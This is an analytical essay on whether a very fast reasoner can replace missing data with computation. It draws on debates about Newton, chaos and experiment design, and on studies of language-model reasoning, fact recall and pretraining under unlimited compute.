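The frames contain almost no information about why the apple accelerates. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this sort of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep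 out draughts. On video, the apples fall side by side without getting any closer, which looks like evidence against Newton to someone who knows nothing of planets.

The frames would fit just as well if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if the camera were inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in it. Checking that gravity weakens with the square of the distance is also hard, because raising an apple by a metre changes its acceleration by about one part in three million. To choose general relativity over Newton, a reasoner would have to notice differences of less than one part in a billion in the apple's fall. Astronomers instead found the evidence in a tiny drift of Mercury's orbit and in starlight bending past the Sun during an eclipse.

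### The cost of describing the scene

Defenders of the three-frame claim replied that an ideal reasoner would compare all the programs that could have produced the frames and favour the short ones, as Solomonoff's predictor does, rather than take measurements as a physicist would. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that the laws of general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while the images supply a couple of megabytes, which sounds like more than enough data.

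Another commenter answered that a program that reproduces the frames also has to specify the camera, the lighting, the apple and where everything is, which takes far more bits than the laws do. The ideal predictor might therefore use clumsier laws if they made the scene easier to describe. The first commenter thought a megabyte might cover both the laws and the scene, but neither had a way to measure how many bits the scene would take.

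Even if the scene takes few bits to describe, frames of a falling apple may not favour Newton's theory. Suppose one theory says everything falls at a constant acceleration, and the other combines Newton's law with an unseen planet. Both need the same description of the camera and apple, so those bits cancel. If the planet's mass, size and position take an extra 200 bits, the constant-acceleration theory starts out 2²⁰⁰ times as probable. Frames that both theories predict equally well don't change this ratio. Newton's theory catches up only if it saves bits elsewhere, for instance by explaining the tides and the Moon's orbit with the same law, while the other theory needs a new rule for each.

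Some defenders argued that general relativity is about as simple as Newton's law to anyone fluent in the right geometry. titotal agreed that it could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but pointed out that the three webcam frames don't include that knowledge. Others said that a photograph shows much more than motion. For example, shading reveals where the light comes from, and water drops show how it bends. This is fair, but a webcam stores only three colour values for each point, far too few to reveal what the apple is made of.

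At the end, titotal revealed that both example pictures, an apple and some grass, were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so a reasoner that confidently deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made. One commenter objected that the artists had modelled their apple on real ones, so the pictures still carry some evidence about the world outside the software.

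The three-frame claim is probably false if it means that the reasoner would have good reason to believe general relativity. At least one commenter who took Yudkowsky's side declined to defend it. None of these objections refutes the more modest claim that scientists leave a lot of information in their data unused.

### What follows and what a reasoner can infer in time

A reasoner may also fail to draw conclusions that its data do support. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a post by a computer scientist who signs as OMN, distinguishes the "maximum inference", meaning everything that follows from the data, from the much smaller amount that a reasoner can infer in the time it has. The sex of a man's third sibling is information-limited if he has mentioned only the first two. The shortest route through a few hundred cities is compute-limited, since it follows from the map, but trying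 every route would take longer than the universe will last. (OMN makes this sound more hopeless than it is, since programs that exploit the structure of the problem have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.)

OMN argues that discovering gravity must also take some minimum number of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. A reasoner can skip steps only if it has already done them and stored the results as abstractions, which are reusable rules and concepts. For example, children who learn the multiplication table, with its hundred or so entries, and the method taught in school can multiply any two eight-digit numbers. A table of all the answers would need about 10¹⁶ entries.

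Precomputing abstractions is more promising than storing answers, because the reasoner doesn't have to guess which questions will come up and the store stays small. But the reasoner still needs a source for its abstractions. OMN concludes that no system, however well designed, can start with no knowledge and immediately become superintelligent.

Commenters mostly accepted that there are limits but doubted that humans are anywhere near them. One wrote that there must be a limit to how fast a computer can multiply, but that they still wouldn't back all of humanity against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981. The commenter also mentioned AlphaZero, which had rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. OMN replied that playing millions of games is a lot of processing, which was the point of the post. But a reasoner with a large S may do a lot of processing in very little time,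 so the argument rules out instant learning but not very fast learning.

Another commenter noted that a reasoner with enough memory could combine the predictions of millions of theories, much as Solomonoff's predictor does, instead of settling on one. It would then expect a dropped cup to fall without having decided why things fall.

### Chaos and the growth of small errors

Even someone who knows all the laws may be unable to predict what happens next. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, bases its argument on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

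A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, double it and drop any whole part. Suppose that the true starting value is 0.301 but an instrument reads 0.300:

| Step | Forecast from 0.300 | What happens from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

The rule is simple and the forecaster makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the error doubles at every step. If the initial error is e and the largest tolerable error is E, the forecast is good for log₂(E/e) steps. With an error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.25, this is about 8 steps. An instrument a million times more precise would add about 20 steps, but a million times faster reasoning would add none, because it would only produce the same wrong forecast sooner.

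Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a physical case, a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 centimetres, and the disks are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball hits a disk a small distance d from where the forecaster expects, the surface there is tilted by at least d/R from the surface at the expected point. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball reaches the next disk off by at least 2Ld/R, or five times the original error. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, and the ball may miss the disk.

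Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows. A pinball is so heavy that the uncertainty principle would in theory allow its starting position to be known more precisely. This makes little difference to the argument, since knowing the position ten million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

Weather is chaotic too, and Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less well than the historical average for the place. They add that a reasoner can often predict averages and patterns when it can't predict particular events, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, but they present this as an open question.

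Critics objected that someone can play a game well without being able to predict it far ahead. In the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that good pinball players do extremely well by catching the ball and sending it along ramps where its path is predictable. Heninger had described this strategy himself. A machine could also watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce, so that it only had to predict one bounce ahead. An error of a tenth of a millimetre would then grow to half a millimetre before the next correction. Engineers control the unstable plasma in fusion reactors in a similar way.

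Speed is very useful here because corrections must arrive in time. But the machine also gets new information from the table by taking a measurement at each bounce. Without a camera, it would lose track of the ball after a dozen bounces.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short reply to the AI Impacts essays, argues that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from making good plans, it should also prevent people from making them, yet people do. The important question is whether people have already found most of the regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that they have. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking a very capable system for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos therefore limits long forecasts much more than it limits plans.

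### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised the idea that a smarter-than-human AI could solve problems such as ageing within days of its creation. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. Kelly argued that nobody could find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Scientists would have to run more experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. They could speed up a simulation of a cell, but they would still have to wait for real cells to grow before they could check the simulation.

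Kelly expected AI to speed up science considerably, but he argued that results would not be instant. Some of his examples go too far. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a particle collider, but they might find a good deal in old collider data. Quantum chemists can also sometimes calculate a property of a molecule instead of measuring it.

*Think Twice* (2013), an essay in reply, gives several cases in which people had what they needed for a discovery but were slow to make it. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but telescopes and microscopes came more than two thousand years later. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as we know they never did. Such cases suggest that missing ideas can hold people back for centuries, although early lens-makers may also have lacked clear enough glass.

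The essay also mentions a portrait of Napoleon, only 6 by 7 pixels and roughly 168 bits, that about half the people in one study recognised. They could do this with so little data because they had seen pictures of him before. They only had to pick him out from the people they knew of, which takes far fewer than 168 bits.

*Think Twice* then lists four ways to get experimental results sooner. Researchers can make each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose better ones. The essay suggests that a more intelligent reasoner might need ten experiments where another would need a thousand. It doesn't show that this is true of ageing, but for some problems we can calculate the reduction exactly.

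### Choosing the right tests

Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest setting at which a valve fails, and there are a million possible settings. Trying them in order from the bottom would take half a million tests on average. A better plan is to test the middle of the remaining range each time. If the valve fails there, the answer is at or below that setting, and otherwise it is above. Each test halves the number of candidates, and since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 tests are enough.

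Statisticians and computer scientists call this active learning, because the learner chooses what to observe. A learner who tested settings at random would do much worse, with about 2,000 candidates left on average after a thousand tests.

A commenter on *That Alien Message* similarly compared two reasoners who get one observation a day. If one eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses each day and the other eliminates a quarter, the first needs 20 days to narrow a million hypotheses to one, and the second needs 49. Small differences in how well they use each observation therefore add up to weeks.

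As with the pooled blood tests, no amount of planning can guarantee an answer in fewer than 20 tests. If each result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, it supplies only about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the engineer needs around 38 tests or more.

Some problems don't allow halving. With a combination lock that has a million possible codes, a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so it eliminates only one code. A genius and a child would both need half a million attempts on average. How many experiments a fast reasoner can avoid depends largely on whether a problem is more like the valve or the lock, and many real problems are probably somewhere in between.

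### Thinking time and waiting time

We can now combine thinking with experiments. Let C be the time a project would spend on thinking at ordinary speed. Let r be the number of rounds, where a round is one wait for the world to answer, as when an experiment runs or a person replies. Let L be the length of each round. If each step has to wait for the one before, a speed-up of S divides the thinking time by S and leaves the waiting unchanged:

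total time = C/S + rL.

Suppose the valve project requires ten years of thought, or about 520 weeks, and 20 one-week tests. At ordinary speed it takes 540 weeks.

| Speed-up | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 weeks | 20 weeks | 540 weeks | 1 |
| 10 | 52 weeks | 20 weeks | 72 weeks | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 weeks | 20 weeks | 25.2 weeks | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 27 |

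A reasoner that thinks a million times faster finishes only 27 times sooner. Even an infinitely fast one could do no better, because the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 + C/(rL). The first hundredfold increase in thinking speed provides most of the gain, and the next ten-thousandfold adds little. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

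This supports Kelly, but the formula treats r as fixed, and a fast reasoner has good reason to reduce it. Suppose a slower team tests a thousand settings, one a week, because working out a cleverer plan would take too long. The tests take about 19 years. A fast reasoner has time to look for the cleverer plan before the first test, and if it finds one that needs only 20 tests, it saves more than 18 of those years.

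Running tests in parallel reduces the rounds further. With k valves on the bench at once, the engineer can space the settings evenly and divide the candidates into k + 1 groups per round, so that r rounds can deal with (k + 1)^r candidates. For a million settings:

| Tests at once | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

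*Think Twice* describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at a time. A bench that could test that many valves at once would need only two rounds. The slow reasoner would then take 522 weeks and the fast one would take two weeks and five minutes, so the same million-fold speed-up now makes the project about 260 times faster.

Parallel testing is wasteful, since nearly a million tests in a single round give the engineer the same 20 bits as 20 tests in sequence. It also requires equipment, which faster thinking doesn't provide. Nor does faster thinking shorten the last round. If the question is whether a treatment lets people live to 120, L is several decades unless researchers can find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. A fast reasoner could do well at looking for such a sign, but only a long trial can confirm that the sign is reliable.

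### What more thought and more data are worth

In many of these calculations, the gain from speed is logarithmic. A million-fold speed-up adds only about 20 bits to a search that tries possibilities one by one, as with the combinations of bridge defects. With that speed-up, a reasoner that looks for theories by trying every program in order of length could consider programs about 20 bits longer. A yes-or-no measurement that rules out half of the possibilities also halves the search, so in cases like these a million-fold speed-up shortens the search about as much as 20 such measurements.

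This exchange is possible only if the data already determine the answer. Otherwise, extra computation can't replace even one measurement.

These small returns come from methods that try possibilities one at a time. More thought may lead to a better method, and nobody has a formula for how much thought that takes. The argument for logarithmic returns is therefore strong for brute search but much weaker for thought in general.

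More data of the same kind can also bring diminishing returns. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many measurements. The information gained, in bits, also grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements. After thousands of frames of the same apple, another thousand would hardly improve the estimate of its acceleration and would not make the cause any clearer.

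A different kind of observation can help far more. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and it accelerates towards the Earth about 3,600 times more slowly. Since 60² is 3,600, this one comparison fits an inverse-square law and is strong evidence against a constant pull. A fast reasoner that had seen only the apple could work out that it should compare falling objects at very different distances, but it would still have to measure the acceleration of a distant one.

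## Experiments with language models: more thinking, same knowledge

It is hard to give a person more time to think without also giving them new information, because people keep reading and talking in the meantime. Separating the two is easier with a language model. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change while it answers questions. If researchers also switch off search and supply no documents, the model has to answer from stored knowledge alone, which is called a closed-book test. They can then compare the same model's answers after 300 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word).

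A model that ran ten times faster could write ten times as many tokens by the same deadline, so longer reasoning is a fair stand-in for speed in that respect. But a model may use the extra tokens badly, perhaps because its training never rewarded it for reasoning at such length. If longer reasoning doesn't help, we can't immediately tell whether the model lacked the fact it needed or failed to retrieve it.

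### Preparing before the question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested precomputation directly in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into a context and a question, and let a model work on the context before it saw the question. They call this sleep-time compute because it uses time when the model would otherwise be idle.

In one of their problems, Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question is how many stack sizes from 1 to 2,024 let Bob win whatever Alice does. A reasoner that has seen only the rules can work out that Bob can win when the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. Once it sees the question, it only has to count the stack sizes in that range that meet this condition, which gives 809.

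In the experiments, models wrote notes on the context before seeing the question, and the notes then replaced the original text. With the notes, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy, both on school word problems and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the word problems and 18 per cent on the competition problems. One of the models, OpenAI's o1, gained little.

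Writing the notes also uses tokens, so a prepared model may do more work in total. Lin and colleagues gave each token written after the question ten times the weight of one written before it, because the user is waiting by then. By this measure, preparation was not worthwhile when few questions followed, but with ten questions about the same context, it cut the average weighted token count per question by a factor of 2.5. Hellman's code-breaking tables were likewise worth building only for an attacker with many similar messages to break.

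Preparation also depends on guessing roughly what the question will be. The researchers used another language model to calculate how probable each question was, given its context, and sorted the word problems into five groups by that probability. Preparation gave a larger advantage when the questions were more predictable.

Unprepared models did slightly better on the word problems when they had plenty of tokens to use after the question. The researchers suspect that the prepared models' notes contained irrelevant material that distracted them. In a software task, where the model had to find which files to change, preparation reduced token use by about a third when the token budget was small, but working without preparation was better with a large one.

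These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones solve such problems much more easily, so the exact savings have probably changed. The experiment still shows that precomputation can work on open-ended questions without a table of every answer. But every fact the models needed was in the problem, so the experiment did not test cases where they lacked a fact.

### Longer reasoning about facts

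Zhao and colleagues, who used the data processing inequality to argue that reasoning can't supply a missing fact, also measured how much it helps in practice to let models reason for longer. Six of their 14 models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and three accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the other five, all small open models, the researchers added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

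The researchers used three closed-book tests. SimpleQA tests short facts, such as who won a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric covers facts people commonly look up, such as the highest hockey stadium in India. FRAMES requires combining facts, such as naming the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say they didn't know.

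Accuracy hardly changed for most models. o4-mini's reasoning became more than eight times longer, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on every test. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES when its effort went from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort, which more than doubled the number of tokens. The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models. Their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6 points as the budget went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut them off before they finished. Doubling the budget from 1,024 tokens didn't improve accuracy on that test any further.

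Longer reasoning often led to more false answers. These are the changes on SimpleQA, as a share of all questions:

| Model | Change in false answers with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

Most of these changes came from how often the models answered rather than declined. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95 per cent of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. By contrast, when longer reasoning removed a false answer from Grok-3 mini, the model declined to answer in 93 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in the rest.

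The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this happens. When the model was asked about an honour a scientist had received, it considered a few possibilities at low effort and then declined to answer. At high effort it proposed "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a web page it couldn't open, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. Shannon similarly warned that a solver who keeps working on a short cipher finds more readings that look convincing.

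Thinking many times in parallel didn't help much either. Five models each answered every question 15 times, and each model's most common answer was used. Accuracy barely changed for most of them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 4 points on SimpleQA. False answers became rarer, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. This is useful because a reasoner that can tell when it lacks a fact can ask someone, but declining doesn't supply the fact.

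### Adding a search tool

The same researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts. In one question, the model must name a 1980s animated film whose allegorical theme was discussed in a 2023 article by someone who shares a name with the winner of a certain architecture medal. When the model could search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut its false answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by over 10 percentage points.

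Zhao and colleagues describe the questions as compute-limited with search and information-limited without it. This description is a little too simple, because a model with a search tool can use extra time to run more searches as well as to think. The 12-point gain therefore comes from both more information and more thinking. The result without search is easier to interpret because the model got much more computation and nothing else. It answered no more questions correctly.

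All 14 models came out in 2025. Later models may be better at stopping at the right point or declining to answer when they lack the knowledge, and different training could eliminate the increase in false answers. More thinking still shouldn't help with facts a model never learned, because the theorem rules that out. But we can't tell from the experiment how many of the missed facts the models had never learned.

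### When reasoning does bring a fact back

If models could say everything they know at once, a little reasoning would be as useless for simple facts as a lot of it. It isn't. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning off, or nearly off, and then allowed an average of roughly 200 to 530 tokens. Accuracy on SimpleQA changed as follows:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Brief reasoning |
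|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 attempted 45 per cent of the questions without reasoning and 56 per cent with it. The share of its attempts that were right also rose, from 45 to 74 per cent, so its improvement didn't come just from guessing more.

Reasoning can help language models even with questions that have a single step. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using a corrected version of SimpleQA in which 90 per cent of the questions have a single step. Reasoning helped about as much with these questions as with the others, although the test contained too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

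They found two reasons why reasoning helps. One is the extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised the model's accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on a second test, EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On the SimpleQA questions, accuracy peaked at about 2,048 tokens of filler and then fell.

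The filler never recovered the full benefit of reasoning, because the content of the reasoning matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such lists from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. The model still did much better than with filler of the same length. Related facts seem to make the missing one easier to retrieve.

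Recalling related facts works badly if those facts are wrong. The model answered 41.4 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly when all the facts it recalled were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Part of the gap arises because the model makes more mistakes on hard questions, both in the facts it recalls and in its answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, but the researchers checked those facts with a web search, so this improvement uses information from outside the model.

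They also gave each model up to 100 attempts at a question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Reasoning greatly improved scores on this measure, in one case nearly doubling them. Solving a question this way shows that the model can produce the answer, but someone who doesn't already know it still has to work out which attempt to believe.

### Stored facts and missing facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue, or asked it the question after the passage, without any reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if the model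 was right more than half the time in either test. They counted it as known only if the model also passed a harder test of four questions without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two questions were about where the band first played and two were about who first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11 to 12 per cent with it. With reasoning, the models trained for it could produce 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that they hadn't stored. Some of those latter successes may be inferences or good guesses, and in others the test may have failed to detect that the model had stored the fact.

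Models recalled rare facts less often, even when they had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most popular. But it could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, against 84.6 per cent of those from the most popular, and reasoning narrowed this gap.

These percentages are probably somewhat high. The passages average more than a hundred words and may contain hints, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out answers that a reader could guess. Nearly every model also trains on Wikipedia, so we can infer little from the results about council records or a foreman's notebook. Gekhman and Eran Ofek worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent, even though the tests differ.

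The findings on recall fit with the flat results from longer reasoning. Some reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't produce immediately, while much longer reasoning recovers few others and can't supply facts the model never stored. Suppose a model has stored 60 facts out of 100 and can produce 40 of them without reasoning. A few hundred tokens of reasoning bring back 12 of the other 20, raising its score from 40 to 52. Another 10,000 tokens might bring back one or two more. The model can't get the 40 facts it never stored except by luck, and if long reasoning makes it more willing to guess at them, it will give more false answers.

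In this example, the 20 facts that the model stored but couldn't produce are compute-limited, and the 40 that it never stored are information-limited. Someone who sees only the wrong answers can't tell the two kinds apart. This somewhat supports the optimist's suspicion that questions that look information-limited may be compute-limited.

A language model may gain more from searching its memory better than from searching it for longer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four models did slightly better on trivia and common search queries when the prompt told them to think step by step. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent on the search queries. Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on new trivia questions and from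 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on the search queries. Its reasoning was only a little longer than before, and it often reached the right answer sooner.

Training changes the parameters, so this isn't a pure test of fixed knowledge. But the improvement carried over to other question sets, which suggests that the model mostly got better at using knowledge it already had. On SimpleQA, whose facts are more obscure, the same training raised the score only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. We would expect such a small gain if a model of that size never stored most of those facts.

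### Obscure facts and the size of the model

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examines what determines how many obscure facts a model holds. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. The questions ask for facts such as the year a small museum opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research field and one of their papers. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

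Such facts are hard to compress. If a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the year takes roughly 9 bits, and general knowledge about museums won't reduce that by much. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so storing more of these facts should require more parameters.

Li's results agree with this. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Larger models are usually also trained on more text, so some of this effect may come from the extra text rather than from greater storage capacity. This makes little difference to the dispute about speed, since a faster reasoner with the same data and methods gains neither text nor parameters.

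Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Other researchers had found that the size needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. If the size needed to recall obscure facts shrank as quickly, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that relies heavily on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

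The uncertainty in Li's estimate allows for an improvement of up to about 4 points a year. But developers have learned to fit much more reasoning skill into a model of a given size, and so far they haven't done the same for obscure facts.

Li also compared 30 models with and without thinking, including several newer than those Zhao and colleagues tested. Thinking raised the scores of 18 models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference at the most obscure level. Some models' scores changed much more than the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points overall, and its score at the second most obscure level rose from 16.5 to 46.4 per cent. It had evidently stored many obscure facts that it couldn't produce without thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals.

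Among the newer models, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5. At the most obscure level, even the best models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, partly by luck. Models seem to learn a fact only when that fact itself is mentioned often enough. For well-known institutions and places, they recognised the name 73 per cent of the time but the founding or opening year only 47 per cent. Bridges were especially hard. Many pages mention a famous bridge, but few give its opening year, and fewer still would mention a repair by one crew in the 1970s.

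The study has weaknesses. Li chose facts that reasoning can't derive, so it is unsurprising that reasoning rarely derives them. A refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, which makes cautious models seem to know less than they do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at one of the harder levels it refused 85 per cent of the questions, compared with 15 per cent for the older model. Li also sorted the questions into levels using six models' answers, and five of those models are among the 93.

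Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, checked an earlier version and found that its scoring method didn't match its description and that its size estimates for commercial models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty and rescored everything. The link between size and score remained under every penalty Li tried, so it is more trustworthy than the size estimates for particular companies' models.

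### Unlimited computation on a fixed text

All these tests used models that were already trained, but a reasoner with a very large S could also spend far more computation on learning from its data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation, and measured how well the models predicted unseen text.

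The measure is called loss, and lower is better. A loss of 3.75 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 2.4 per cent on average (using the geometric mean). At a loss of 3.17, that probability is about 4.2 per cent.

The standard ways of spending more computation soon stopped working. When the researchers repeated the text too many times or made the model too large, it began to memorise accidents of the training text and its predictions on new text got worse. The best loss they could reach in this way was 3.75. They then made the penalty on large parameter values, which discourages this kind of memorising, up to 30 times stronger than usual. Larger models now did steadily better, and the results fitted the formula

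loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, but the 3.43 remains. At 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the formula already gives about 3.47, so an infinitely large model would be only slightly better.

A different method lowered the limit. The researchers trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimated the best loss that this approach could reach:

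| Method | Lowest loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Stronger penalty, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many such models, averaged | 3.17 |

Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to get down to 3.17. This estimate relies on several extrapolations, each based on the last. The best result the researchers actually obtained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

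So a learner with a lot of computation can get several times more out of the same text than standard methods do. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's more modest claim that people leave much of the information in their data unused. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained on the real text mixed with text written by an identical earlier model did better than the earlier model. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because everything the new model learned still came from the original 200 million tokens, and the earlier model had failed to learn all of it.

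More text would still lower the loss far more than more computation would. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text, where they estimated a loss of about 1.9. Reducing the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 covers roughly a third of the distance from 3.75 to 1.9, and with only 200 million tokens none of their methods would get below 3.17, even with infinite computation.

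The limit of 3.17 is specific to these methods, not a proven minimum. Better training lowered it twice in one study, and someone may well lower it again. The models were also tiny by current standards, and leading models train on trillions of tokens. The study's formulas predict about the same advantage with more text, but the researchers haven't tested this near that scale.

Loss also averages over all of a text, which is mostly ordinary grammar and common knowledge. A model that predicts as well as one trained on five times more text has learned these general patterns better, but it hasn't learned the particular facts in the text it wasn't trained on. If the only account of a bridge repair was in the missing four-fifths, the model might describe very well how crews repair bridges without having learned what happened to that one.

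## Observed cases: when computation replaced missing records and when it did not

A model that never read about a bridge repair can still report the repair if other text it read implies that it happened. In an experiment, researchers can control what the model has read. Outside experiments, people often learn that their data implied an answer only when someone derives it. In 2026, AI systems derived many answers that experts had failed to find for decades, including some that people had looked for in archives and memories. In other fields, researchers have made progress mainly by measuring more.

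### Open problems in mathematics

Every mathematical question that the axioms decide is compute-limited, since a mathematician who can't answer it lacks a proof, not an observation.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November with Claude. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community around the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The proof also means that Joseph Shunia's 120-state machine never halts.

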